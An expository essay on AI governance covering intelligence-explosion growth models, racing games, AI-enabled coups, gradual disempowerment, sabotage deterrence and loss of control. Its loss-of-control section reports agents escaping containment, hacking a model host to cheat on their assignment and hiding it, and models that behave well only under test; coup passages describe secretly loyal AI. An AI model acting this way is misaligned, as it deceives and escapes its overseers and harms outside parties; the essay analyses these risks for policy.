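C is cognitive labour, or thinking done by people or AI. P is physical inputs such as laboratory equipment, pilot plants and manual work, and γ is the share of the weight given to cognitive labour. A is the level of technology, which economists measure by how much an economy produces from given amounts of labour and capital. α is a constant.

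The other two exponents represent diminishing returns. Researchers who work at the same time duplicate one another's efforts, so MacAskill and Moorhouse set λ at 0.75, which means that a hundred times the research effort makes progress only about thirty times faster. Ideas also get harder to find. Since 1930 the effective number of researchers has risen about twentyfold, while technology has kept improving at roughly the same rate. MacAskill and Moorhouse set β at 2.4 to match this, so that after technology has doubled, the same effort yields about a fifth of the growth it did before.

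If only cognitive labour (C) matters (γ = 1), then for AI to raise the growth rate tenfold overnight, with physical inputs and the level of technology unchanged, C^0.75 must rise by a factor of 10. C itself must therefore rise by a factor of 10^(1/0.75), or about 21. But about 70% of American research spending goes to labour and 30% to everything else. With γ at 0.7, the exponent on C drops to 0.7 × 0.75 = 0.525, and the same tenfold acceleration requires 10^(1/0.525), or about 80, times as much cognitive labour.

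Research effort would then have to keep growing to hold the new pace, because ideas become scarcer as technology improves. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that total research effort would have to double about every year, or grow roughly a thousandfold over the decade. The table extends their formula to cases where physical inputs have more weight, still assuming that those inputs don't grow.

| Weight on physical inputs | Cognitive labour for an immediate tenfold speed-up | Cognitive labour by the end of a century-in-a-decade |
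|---|---|---|
| 0% | 21 times | 1,000 times |
| 30% | 80 times | about 19,000 times |
| 50% | about 460 times | 1 million times |
| 70% | about 28,000 times | 10 billion times |

They compare this with the likely supply of research effort. Human research effort grows by about 4% a year. AI research effort has been growing at least 25-fold a year, because running a model of a given ability gets about ten times cheaper each year while the stock of chips for running models grows 2.5-fold. In their conservative scenario, training runs stop growing and the other trends slow down, so AI research effort grows about fivefold a year, or ten-million-fold over the decade.

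Ten million is more than enough for the first three rows but far too little for the last. On these figures, the argument fails if physical inputs carry more than about 57% of the weight. Research budgets suggest that the true share is lower, but they reflect spending while thinking is expensive, so they can't settle what would limit laboratories once thinking was nearly free.

The formula's shape matters more than any of these numbers. It implies that enough extra thinking can always make up for missing equipment, which is doubtful for a drug trial that has to follow patients for five years. In a footnote, MacAskill and Moorhouse try a different curve, suggested by the economist Phil Trammell, in which returns to extra researchers fall much faster. Ten million times the effort then raises growth only about thirteenfold, even ignoring the growing scarcity of ideas. They concede that with this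 curve "the case no longer seems clear".

They have several replies to the worry about bottlenecks. Total progress is an average across fields, so fast progress in mathematics, computer science and simulation-heavy biology could make up for slow progress in particle physics. Where experiments are scarce, AI could devote the equivalent of millions of years of human work to choosing the best ones and learning as much as possible from the results. Robots could in time expand the physical inputs as well. A humanoid robot costs about $100,000 and could work about five times as many hours as an employee paid $50,000 a year, so if it could do the job, it would pay for itself within six months. Robots and factories that build more of each other could then double industrial output every few years, or even faster.

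The point about averages is correct, but it makes the argument less useful to a government. A decade with a hundred years of progress in mathematics and ten in medicine would count as very fast, but it would create quite different problems from a decade with the reverse. A health ministry and a cyber-defence agency need separate forecasts, which a single aggregate growth rate can't provide.

If the argument holds even roughly, the difficulty for policy is that people won't make decisions any faster as change accelerates. At ten times the pace of history, the 13-day Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours. MacAskill and Moorhouse also imagine the last century's inventions arriving on their actual dates, but with everybody awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

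### AI as a normal technology

The main rival assumption is that conditions outside the laboratory determine how fast change happens. Scepticism about superintelligence as a guide to policy goes back to at least 2023, when the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank, warned that hype about it could mislead policymakers. The warning was easy to accept because, at the start of that year, the best models did little better than guessing on hard science questions. By early 2025 the best models beat experts with doctorates on the same kind of question, so sceptics needed an argument that didn't rely on AI being weak.

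The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor called AI a "normal technology" in an April 2025 essay. They also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, and in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) they stress that "normal" doesn't mean mundane or predictable. Watters (2026) still objects to the label in *Refusing "Normal Technology"*, a talk for a series of critical perspectives on AI in education.

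"AI as Normal Technology" distinguishes between inventing a method, building products with it, and getting people to change how they work. Only the first happens at the speed of AI research. Electric generators had been running for nearly forty years before they showed up in productivity figures, because factory owners gained little until they rebuilt their factories around production lines. Where mistakes are dangerous, the need for safety also causes delay. A widely sold tool for predicting sepsis looked accurate when its maker tested it, but one of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, and in real hospitals it missed two thirds of cases. Self-driving cars took two decades to improve through repeated driving, data collection and retraining, because no one could let them learn by crashing. A chess program can complete a similar cycle in hours.

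Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to stay in control for a related reason. In their view, control depends on power, the ability to change one's surroundings, and humans have always got theirs from tools. They argue that AI should therefore be compared with people who use AI, and they doubt that AI alone will greatly outperform those people in most real work. Companies can also audit and monitor their systems, restrict what they can reach, and build in automatic shut-offs, and badly controlled AI would lose money. Their analysis leaves out military AI, which is a large gap for anyone worried about rivalry between states.

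They conclude that governments should gather evidence and build *resilience*, the capacity to absorb harm from any source. They reject drastic measures designed for uncontrollable superintelligence, because these would make matters much worse if AI turned out to be a normal technology. The argument has force, because a government that confined advanced AI to two or three licensed companies would concentrate power even if superintelligence never came.

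The strongest reply is that AI research avoids most of these delays. A laboratory that uses AI to write its training code needs no approval from a medical regulator, can change its working methods within a week, and can quickly tell whether an idea worked. Patel compares this with mathematics, where AI recently solved one of the Millennium Prize problems in 88 hours. The philosopher Toby Ord has objected that AI still shows very little sign of asking powerful questions or opening up new fields. Patel answers that AI solved the problem without that ability, and that AI companies need it less than mathematicians do because they want training recipes that work and care little about theory.

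Slow diffusion also gives less protection against loss of control than against job losses. Narayanan and Kapoor argued in 2025 that the risks come mostly from deployment, so fast progress in the laboratory was not alarming in itself. Christiano thinks that a system trained entirely inside a data centre could still be so capable that humans would have very little chance of controlling it. If he is right, the point of no return might come before anyone adopts the product.

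The two sides have moved closer on this question. In September 2026, Anthropic published a chart that put the share of its AI research and development led by Claude at 26%, up from under 1% in February. Narayanan, commenting on the chart, denies that it shows an intelligence explosion is near. He says many companies now have AI write nearly all their code, yet they still need engineers, and it remains unclear whether software has got better for its users. He expects the same in research, where humans will keep the tasks that nobody can specify well enough to hand over. But he thinks this human bottleneck keeps people in control, and that a fully closed loop, in which AI builds its successors unaided, could remove that bottleneck. He would rather regulate that loop than set thresholds for computing power.

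Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, go further and call for "dramatic institutional change". They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, and they no longer stop at identifying bottlenecks. If clinical trials hold up new drugs, for instance, they ask how to make trials faster. They still doubt that AI can do research on its own. In their tests, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected papers that the best AI agents had produced on open-ended questions. Narayanan says this limitation might soon disappear, so he leaves it out of his argument.

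In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel concedes that current models lack basic learning abilities and that a system like GPT-6 can't simply take over all white-collar work. His forecast is about AI's effect on AI research, which he expects to come first.

The evidence from 2026 fits fast progress inside the laboratories and much slower change outside them. METR measured a doubling in one company's progress on well-defined tasks, which is far smaller than a tenfold acceleration in all technology and measures something different. The doubling is evidence against the idea that AI will speed up AI research only a little, but the normal-technology view never really depended on that idea. People still disagree about whether the slower outside world can restrain what happens in the laboratories or will only find out about it late.

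In *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, Smith (2026) doubts that the safety debate should revolve around this question. He had earlier published a guest article by the writer Ramez Naam, who argued that no explosion is imminent. Smith's doubt is reasonable for problems that depend on the third assumption. Governments already measure wages and output, so they can write a tax on AI profits or a plan for displaced workers to take effect when those figures change. They can't safely wait for such changes before regulating AI that builds its own successors, because the figures might not change until it was too late.

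### Leaving the rest to superintelligence

A fast transition can seem to justify working only on alignment now and leaving everything else until later. The argument is that a misaligned superintelligence would take over, so no plan for wealth or digital minds would matter, while an aligned one would be much better than we are at solving those problems. MacAskill and Moorhouse call this an "all or nothing" view and devote much of their paper to it.

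The argument for waiting for AI to solve a problem holds in some cases. If AI will soon transform drug discovery, then money spent now on conventional drug research helps only the patients who fall ill before that happens. But the argument depends on help arriving before the problem, and some problems will probably come first. AI that is good at persuasion may appear before AI that can help a government deal with it. A group might also use an AI system short of superintelligence to seize a country or a company. The same group would then control the superintelligence when it arrived, so no one else could use it to remove them. Aligning the superintelligence with its users wouldn't solve this, because it would help the group stay in power.

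The chance to solve other problems comes before the problems themselves arise. Governments are already setting norms on autonomous weapons, and MacAskill and Moorhouse expect major agreements on outer space by around 2027. The last significant space agreement has stayed almost unchanged for nearly sixty years. Rivals can also bargain more easily before anyone knows who will win.

Institutions are slow for reasons that intelligence doesn't remove. A superintelligence might draft an excellent treaty in a second, but ministers would still have to read it, trust it and persuade their voters to accept it. Elections happen every few years, so whoever holds office when the transition begins will probably hold it for most of an intelligence explosion. Governments also need to prepare before they can use AI advice. Officials who work on sensitive subjects in Britain and the United States can't easily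 use the best publicly available models. A leader who prefers loyal advisers may well prefer a flattering AI.

The table applies this reasoning to the main problems.

| Problem | Can it wait for aligned superintelligence? |
|---|---|
| Loss of control over AI | No. Until someone solves it, nobody can trust the help |
| Seizure of power by those who control AI | No. It could happen with weaker systems, and the winners would own the later ones |
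| Highly destructive weapons | No, if they come before AI that can defend against them |
| Damage to public reasoning | No. It would also make people worse at using good advice |
| Races between companies or states | No. Agreements to restrain them take years |
| Government too slow to respond | No. Reforming an institution is itself slow |
| Sharing the wealth | In part. The amounts can wait, but a binding promise to share can't |
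| Digital minds | In part. Better theories of consciousness can wait, but the first laws may set lasting precedents |
| Claims to resources in space | In part. States could agree now to hold off, and decide on the division later |
| Cures for ageing, and nanotechnology | Mostly yes |

The entry on space shows that an agreement to delay can turn an urgent problem into one that can wait. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that states could agree not to send settlement probes beyond the Solar System for now. That would leave time to consult a superintelligence about who should own the stars before anyone has to decide.

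The same cases also suggest some caution about acting early. If a space agreement will last sixty years, it is worth influencing before it is signed, but any mistakes in it could last as long. People also know far less now about digital minds or an automated economy than they will midway through the transition. For problems that can partly wait, the safest early rules are probably those that keep choices open, such as a moratorium, an expiry date or a duty to review.

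## Assumptions about who builds it, and the concentration of power

Policy advice depends on who will have superintelligence as well as when it will arrive. Two analysts who both expect it in 2029 can give opposite advice if one assumes that an American company will have it a few months before its competitors, and the other assumes that a Chinese ministry will have it or that the system will no longer be under anyone's control. Writers often assume an answer without arguing for it, just by writing "the US", "the lab" or "humanity". An analysis has to take a position on at least five points.

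| Choice | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| A company or a state | A company answers to courts, shareholders and a government. A state has an army, and may answer to nobody |
| One leader or several | A single leader can slow down without losing its place. Close rivals mostly can't |
| Rivals can catch up, or can't | If they can, coming first is worth a few good years. If they can't, it may be worth everything |
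| Leaders control their own organisation, or don't | Spies can copy a model and staff can plant instructions in it, so the official owner may not be the real one |
| AI is a tool, or an actor with its own goals | A tool strengthens its owner. An actor may replace the owner |

Losing control of an organisation and losing control of an AI system are related failures. Dafoe, in *AI Governance*, notes that societies have never fully solved the older problem of controlling armies, companies and political parties. The existing solutions are a patchwork, and their failures lead to military coups and corporate scandals. Dafoe expects the two problems to make each other worse. For example, a board that can't restrain its chief executive can't restrain the executive's AI either.

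### One race under different assumptions

Many politicians and AI executives think their country should hurry to build powerful AI before its rivals do, even if doing so reduces safety. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, ask whether racing is in a country's own interest. They imagine two countries, A and B, that each decide whether to race, and they score the results for each. Only the order of the scores is meaningful. The first three rows below give their scores for A. The fourth is an added illustration.

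| Assumption | Neither races | Only A races | Both race | Only B races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racing alone brings dominance | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| The same, but a two-way race is very dangerous | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| The same, but the winner's lead may not last | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Nobody can control the AI that wins | 3 | 1 | −1 | 0 |

If racing alone brings dominance, A should race whatever B does. Racing gives A a payoff of 4 instead of 3 if B holds back, and at least 1 instead of 0 if B races. B reasons the same way, so both race and end up worse off than if neither had, which game theorists call a prisoner's dilemma.

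For the case where rivals can instead catch up, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum lower the score for racing alone from 4 to 3 and conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. This is true only in the strict sense that racing is no longer better whatever B does. A now does equally well either way if B holds back, but still does better by racing if B races, so a nervous government would race anyway. Restraint becomes the better choice only if racing alone is worth less than mutual restraint and A has some trust in B. If racing alone scored 2.5, for example, A should hold back only if it thought B was more than two-thirds likely to do the same.

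Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think such trust is possible, because a country that starts racing makes its rival more likely to race too. In mid-2025 they saw no full race between governments. States were investing little in the most advanced systems, researchers still moved between countries, and many companies let anyone download their best models.

Treating AI as an actor changes the result more than anything else. If the winning system takes control from whoever built it, country A does better by holding back, whatever country B does, and both countries want the same thing. They may still race, because a government that expects to control its AI has no reason to listen to one that doesn't. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum mostly set this case aside, though they mention that human extinction may be much worse than domination by a rival.

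### Decisive strategic advantage and the singleton

A *decisive strategic advantage* is a lead large enough for its holder to dominate all rivals. Bostrom's original definition, which Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum quote, requires advantages "sufficient to enable [one] to achieve complete world domination". Critics writing in Lawfare object that the idea of an AI race implies a finish line, which they say doesn't exist. A decisive advantage would be that finish line. Without such an advantage, AI would be more like economic growth, where a country that falls behind can catch up later or join others against the leader.

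A decisive advantage is an ability, whereas a singleton is a form of world order. Bostrom and colleagues say the agency at the top of a singleton must be able to defeat any internal or external challenge to its rule, and must control matters such as taxation and territory. A state with a decisive advantage could choose not to use it. A singleton could also form without anyone having had such an advantage, if the major powers agreed to a world government because they saw no other way to manage new technology.

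Bostrom and colleagues regard a decisive advantage as both a danger and a possible remedy. It could let whoever came first determine the whole future. But they write that if somebody invents a cheap doomsday weapon, it might be good for some actor to have enough power to stop its spread. Whether people agree will depend on whether they fear tyranny or doomsday weapons more, and on who the actor is.

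The case for racing also depends on how large the lead has to be. Advocates tend to imagine a level of AI that would let its owner dominate everybody one level below. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum find it more plausible that the owner would need to be at level 30 while the others were at level 15, because factories would still have to build the new weapons and the rivals might have nuclear missiles.

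A gap this wide is hard to keep. On a five-level scale of computer security, AI companies reach about level two or three, and only level five would keep out the most capable state spies. A country that falls behind could steal the leader's model, if it has people who can run and improve it. It could also train its own model on the leader's outputs (distillation) or attack the leader's data centres.

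The researchers Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney raise a similar doubt, noting that the United States and China are probably only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that fully automated AI research might turn a lead of months into superintelligence and leave everyone else far behind. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer that a process this fast is also a likely way for the leader to lose control of its own systems, in which case no country has the advantage, though an AI system might. Bostrom and colleagues allow for this, saying that the advantage could go to "the initial superintelligent AI, or the entity controlling that AI".

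### How a fixed lead can grow

Whether a short lead can become decisive depends partly on the shape of economic growth. Even ordinary differences in growth add up. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that if the American economy had grown by 1.5% a year between 1950 and 2020 instead of about 3%, it would have ended up roughly the size of Germany's. In their toy model, one country can pull away from another even if both follow exactly the same growth path.

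In the model, country B's economy has size e^(t^n) at time t, where e is about 2.718. Country A is one unit of time ahead on the same curve, so its economy has size e^((t+1)^n). Dividing one by the other gives:

A's size ÷ B's size = e^((t+1)^n − t^n)

If n = 1, both economies grow at a constant rate and the exponent is always 1, so A stays about 2.7 times as large as B. If n = 2, growth speeds up and the exponent becomes (t+1)² − t², or 2t + 1, which keeps rising.

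| Time | B's size (n = 2) | A's size (n = 2) | Ratio (n = 2) | Ratio (n = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2.7 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| 1 | 2.7 | 55 | 20 | 2.7 |
| 2 | 55 | 8,100 | 150 | 2.7 |
| 3 | 8,100 | 8.9 million | 1,100 | 2.7 |

A stays the same amount of time ahead of B. At time 2, B reaches the size that A had at time 1, but by then A is almost 150 times that size.

However, one unit is a very long lead. In the steady case, it is the time an economy takes to grow 2.7-fold, or about a third of a century at 3% a year. If n = 2 and the lead is c units, the ratio is e^(2ct + c²). With a lead of one unit, A is 20 times as large as B once B has grown 2.7-fold. To reach the same ratio with a lead of half a unit, B has to grow about 1,900-fold. With a quarter of a unit, B has to grow about 900 trillion-fold, and physical limits would surely stop it before then. A lead of a few months therefore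 matters in this model only if economies are already multiplying within months.

MacAskill and Moorhouse offer the model only as an illustration, and it leaves out nearly everything that could help B. B could copy A's inventions, buy its machines or sabotage its power stations. B would also catch up eventually if both economies stopped growing at the same maximum size. But while A is ahead, it could take things that B will need later. MacAskill and Moorhouse mention rare earth minerals, the best sites for power generation, solar farms on the high seas, patents on a huge scale, and regulations written to suit the leader. A country could secure many of these during a fairly brief lead, so the effects could last even if the lead stopped growing.

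### Taking power with obedient machines

A country can be far ahead of its rivals while a handful of its citizens control the AI. Until now, anyone who wanted to rule alone has needed many people to collect taxes, run prisons and put down uprisings, and these people can refuse or change sides. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that AI could remove this check. A ruler who replaces officials and soldiers with machines that follow every order no longer needs anyone's agreement. Surveillance systems can then pick out dissenters, and strikes achieve little if the economy doesn't need the strikers. Bostrom and colleagues add that such a regime could keep more of the country's output for itself, since it would have fewer supporters to pay.

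Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, cited by MacAskill and Moorhouse, describe three ways an AI-enabled coup could start. The head of a state or company could insist on AI systems openly loyal to them personally. A developer could give the systems a secret loyalty that inspectors miss and that has no visible effect until the systems are running an army. Or a few people could have sole access to AI good enough at strategy and hacking to do the work of a large conspiracy.

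*AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) gives an example of sole access. A company executive and a few trusted researchers have unrestricted use of a model the company hasn't released, and they begin to use it for their own ends. A coup carried out this way would need very few conspirators, while an ordinary coup needs many, any of whom could give it away.

Nobody is known to have tried any of this, so the argument depends on whether the mechanisms are plausible. Secret loyalties become dangerous mainly if an army gives weapons to systems that it can't inspect properly, and an army can refuse to do that. Exclusive access is harder to prevent because it needs no decision by the army and already exists in a mild form, since AI companies use their new models internally before anyone outside sees them. MacAskill and Moorhouse also suggest that a company at the frontier could build an automated army from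 scratch. That would require an industrial boom far beyond anything in today's economy, and the government would have to fail to notice the factories.

Human soldiers sometimes refuse illegal orders. How often AI soldiers would refuse them depends largely on how their designers train them. An AI army that reliably refused unconstitutional orders might be harder to use in a coup than a human one. Alignment doesn't guarantee such refusals, because the developers or users whose goals the AI pursues may be the people planning the coup.

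To spread power more widely, MacAskill and Moorhouse also recommend distributing data centres and the chip supply chain across several democracies, and keeping the best AI available to many parties. This conflicts with the aim of keeping dangerous abilities away from terrorists. For example, a government that licenses only two companies makes it harder to build bioweapons, but it also makes it easier to stage a coup.

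### Losing influence without a coup

People could also lose power without anyone taking it from them. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) start from the observation that economies and governments serve human interests both because people steer them deliberately, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and because these institutions need people. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy, and about 60% of national income goes to labour. Companies produce coffee because customers have money to buy it, and most customers have money because employers need their work.

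States and companies serve people's interests partly because they need people's work. If AI does that work, this reason disappears, and Kulveit and colleagues think we have underestimated its importance because we have never lived without it. A state that gets its revenue from taxes on AI profits has little incentive to give its citizens a say. Companies that insist on human decisions lose business to companies that don't. The winners can then spend their profits on lobbying and shaping public opinion, which makes it harder for people to use politics to repair the economic damage.

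In the milder version, people remain well off, perhaps through shares or a basic income, but gradually lose influence over the economy. In the worse version, the economy looks rich by standard economic measures, but AI systems outbid people for land and energy until people can't afford even necessities.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that human ownership of AI companies might not stop this process, even though owners can tell their machines what to do. The machines would work too fast, and on too large a scale, for anyone to oversee them closely, and some AI systems might in effect own themselves. The oversight problem is the stronger objection, because a legislature can refuse to let software own property but has no way to make a shareholder understand millions of decisions a day.

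The precautions against a coup do little to stop this process and might speed it up. Competition among many AI companies is a good safeguard against a takeover by one of them, but it also pushes each company to cut its human staff out of decisions. There is also no conspiracy to expose, since every step can be legal and profitable. Kulveit and colleagues say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing the process.

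### Continuity, and why a critic might want it

Bostrom and colleagues distinguish two ways the transition could change the distribution of wealth and power. *Concentration* means that the distribution becomes more unequal, in the extreme case until one person owns everything. *Permutation* means that people's future positions become unrelated to their present ones. The gaps between rich and poor could stay the same while who is rich and who is poor changes.

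Permutation can work like a lottery in which people hold tickets in proportion to their present wealth, so that each person's expected wealth stays the same. It can also reassign people's positions at random, regardless of what they had before. Investors normally protect themselves against the first kind of risk by diversifying, but that may not work in a fast transition. Ordinary people can't buy shares in a secretive start-up, and by the time a new industry is visible, most of its growth may be over.

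The desideratum of *continuity* asks policymakers to keep both kinds of change no larger than necessary.

Someone who thinks the present distribution is unjust, and so might see no reason to protect it, still has a reason to oppose concentration, because it would make the injustice worse. This reason is more direct than the usual one, that egalitarians want smaller gaps and not different winners, which only addresses permutation, a change in who holds which share. Power matters here as well as money. Bostrom and colleagues observe that most people would rather be certain of controlling their own life than have a 10% chance of controlling ten people's lives and a 90% chance of controlling none. Even a poor person has some power to lose if they have a vote and a job that their employer needs done.

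The critic should still ask what is supposed to continue. If the richest tenth of a country earn 30% of its wages and own 70% of its capital, and wages are 60% of all income, they receive 46% of the total (0.6 × 30% + 0.4 × 70%). If AI then reduces wages to nothing, their share rises to 70%, although no property has changed hands. Protecting everyone's present property would therefore allow the concentration that continuity is meant to prevent. A critic can accept continuity of income and influence but reject continuity of ownership, though a wealthy investor may take "continuity" to mean keeping what they own.

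That leaves the revolutionary, who wants the present order to collapse and hopes for something better afterwards. A revolutionary has no principled reason to favor continuity, only a practical one. If the order collapsed during the transition, whoever controlled the AI would probably decide what came next.

### States that threaten sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) treats states as the main actors. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang is now Meta's chief AI officer. They expect that any major power would sabotage a rival's project before it produced an AI that could dominate that power. They call the resulting stand-off Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

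A state might carry out these threats in stages, beginning with covert sabotage, moving on to open cyberattacks, and finally bombing the data centres. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) suggests that something like this may happen by default, and that it would be stable only if each side could see what the other was building and stop it. Hendrycks and colleagues want to make it more stable with inspections, agreed steps of escalation and data centres placed far from cities. They prefer this to leaving developers alone, to a moratorium that nobody could verify, and to a national project aimed at monopoly, which rivals would discover and might attack.

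The comparison with nuclear weapons is loose. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, argues that nuclear deterrence depends on a clear red line, and nobody would mistake a nuclear attack for something else. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that MAIM works differently. It relies on the threat of prevention, which they liken to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme, so it doesn't need retaliation or even proof of who carried out the sabotage.

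Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) does need some idea of what would trigger an attack. Hendrycks has proposed that the trigger be a fleet of thousands of AIs doing fully automated AI research. *Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), objects that a country could approach this line in steps too small to justify a strike. Events since then support the objection. Claude's share of Anthropic's AI research rose during 2026, for example, and no single day stands out as the moment for a rival to act.

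Hendrycks and Khoja respond that vague thresholds can still deter rivals. American generals have never said exactly how severe a cyberattack would have to be to trigger a nuclear response, and no rival has tested the limit. But an attack on a power grid is a deliberate hostile act, whereas a company can drift into automated research in the ordinary course of business, without anyone deciding to provoke a foreign power.

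MIRI also doubts that sabotage would do more than delay a project. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably reached only about 11% of those it could have affected, and a developer whose training run is corrupted can return to an earlier copy. In the war games that MIRI describes, the United States and China often sabotaged each other's projects, which slowed both and stopped neither. A delay won't deter a state that believes superintelligence would give it permanent security, so its rivals would have to threaten something worse than the loss of the project. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that sabotage is useful even if it only slows a rival down, because the rival has to spend money protecting its data centres, which reveals its intentions. That is a reasonable defence of sabotage, but it is a much weaker claim than saying that rivals would deter each other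 from building superintelligence.

Deterrence also depends on beliefs that governments may not have. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, says each government must take superintelligence seriously, know that another one does too, and expect an attack if it goes ahead. North Korea built nuclear weapons because it judged, correctly, that nobody would go far enough to stop it. Hendrycks and Khoja think security services would prepare for sabotage anyway, because they already spy on rivals and plan attacks on their computers. But those plans deter a rival only if it believes a president would use them.

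David Abecassis has argued that automated research might produce superintelligence within days or weeks, too fast for a rival to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections give months to years. If Abecassis is right, states would have to threaten action much earlier. MIRI wants them to do so in any case, and suggests red lines around making advanced chips or gathering them in large data centres, which outsiders can monitor more easily. These red lines would mean losing some of AI's benefits.

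Researchers at RAND assume instead that the loser of the race could recover. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) traces the danger of an all-out race to the belief that whoever comes first will stay far ahead. It draws on the Cold War for ways to make the AI ecosystem more resilient, which would deter conflict without holding back American technology. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* combines resilience with mutual restraint as an alternative to threats of preventive war. RAND has also argued that countries or companies that lose the race to advanced AI could later pull ahead if they cope better with the disruption AI causes. This advice is good if leads are temporary, but it would not help much against a rival with a decisive advantage.

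Neither MAIM nor the RAND proposals do much about a seizure of power from within a country. Both treat each country as a single actor run by its government. If a company executive used an unreleased model against the government, a foreign airstrike on the company's data centre would be a poor remedy.

### How few actors there are

MAIM and the coup scenarios both assume that only a few organisations can build the most advanced AI. This is still true at the frontier. Hendrycks and Khoja estimate that frontier development needs billions of dollars of hardware, which fills data centres too large and hot to hide easily. As of December 2026, three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, have the strongest public models.

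Many more developers are a little way behind the frontier than at it. The best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, come from China and are some months behind. MacAskill and Moorhouse give two trends that explain this. The computing power used in the largest training runs has grown about 4.5-fold a year, so reaching the frontier keeps getting more expensive. Meanwhile, better methods have cut the computing power needed for any given level of ability to about a third of the previous year's level each year, so developers can match last year's frontier for less money.

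Suppose a follower has a tenth of the leader's computing power. If its computing power stops growing, better methods alone will let it match today's best model in about two years, but the leader will have better models by then. If its computing power grows as fast as the leader's, it stays about eleven months behind, because its effective computing power rises 13.5-fold a year (4.5-fold from more computing power times 3-fold from better methods). This assumes that the follower learns the better methods as soon as the leader does. Secrecy would lengthen the gap, while theft and distillation would shorten it. Comparisons of public models understate the gap, because the leading companies have stronger models that they haven't released.

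It is therefore fair to assume that few actors will have the newest abilities, but not that few will have abilities that are a year or two old. A group that planned to seize power with a model nobody else had might have only months before others could defend themselves with something similar. But a state that bombed the three largest data centres would not destroy the copies of slightly older models already on other people's computers. If those models were good enough to design a dangerous weapon, the threat of sabotage would come too late.

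A follower that stays eleven months behind the leader is in the same position as country B in the growth model. While progress is steady, the gap represents the same amount of progress every year. If the leader's pace doubles, the same eleven months contain almost two years of progress at the old rate. METR found that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled on well-defined tasks.

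## Loss of control, races between developers and proposals to prohibit superintelligence

When new models arrive faster, developers and regulators have less time to find each one's faults. The law usually deals with faulty products by having inspectors test a sample before sale, manufacturers recall products if faults turn up later, and courts and insurers ensure that injured people are compensated. These measures assume that someone can detect the fault, undo it and put a price on the harm. *Loss of control*, in which people can no longer correct an AI system or shut it down, could make all three assumptions false.

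### Faults that nobody can find or undo

Unlike a car, an AI system that understood its situation could behave well only when inspectors were watching. Recent models often recognise tests, which makes good results less reassuring. Engineers who distrust a test can usually take the product apart, but inspecting the inside of a model helps less because it is made of hundreds of billions of numbers. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, points out that nobody can say with certainty why a model made a particular choice, or how it would act in situations unlike its training.

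Some systems already try to hide what they do. According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find the answers to their assignment. They tried to conceal the cheating, and acknowledged to one another that they were going against their supervisors' instructions. The concealment failed, but a more capable system might hide its actions well enough that nobody would find out.

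Car recalls work because cars don't resist them. A developer can withdraw an AI model that runs only on its own servers, but it can't take back an open-weight model once people have downloaded it, even if the model is harmless. An order to withdraw a system would achieve nothing if the system had copied itself to other computers or controlled the machines its overseers would need to stop it.

Liability fails because a company can't lose more than it owns. Suppose a company is worth $1 trillion, and its next training run has a 1% chance of causing $100 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $1 trillion, but the company's expected loss is only $10 billion, so a profit of $20 billion would make the gamble worthwhile to its shareholders. Insurance wouldn't correct this, because insurers set premiums from past claims and nobody has ever made a claim for loss of control. Bostrom and colleagues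 also mention wrongdoers who can't pay for the damage they cause, and add that no one can compensate a victim who is dead.

Instead of relying on recall, governments require approval before anyone uses a nuclear plant or a new medicine, and they could require the same for AI. But approval depends on having a test that a dangerous system would fail. Without such a test, the regulator has to either trust the developer or refuse every developer.

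### Why careful developers cut corners

Developers who understand the danger may still join the race. Elon Musk, whose company xAI builds frontier models, has called AI a fundamental risk to civilisation, and Scher and colleagues report that he has indicated he takes part because the race would go on without him. Bostrom and colleagues expect that a race would reduce spending on safety research and make developers less willing to wait for tests or use control methods that slow a system down.

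*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) models a race between teams to build the first superintelligence. Each team has some ability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins, so adding safety slows a team by an equal amount. The winner's s is also the probability that its system is safe. If the system is unsafe, every team gets 0. If it is safe, the winner gets 1 and each loser gets 1 − e, where e measures enmity between teams. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster.

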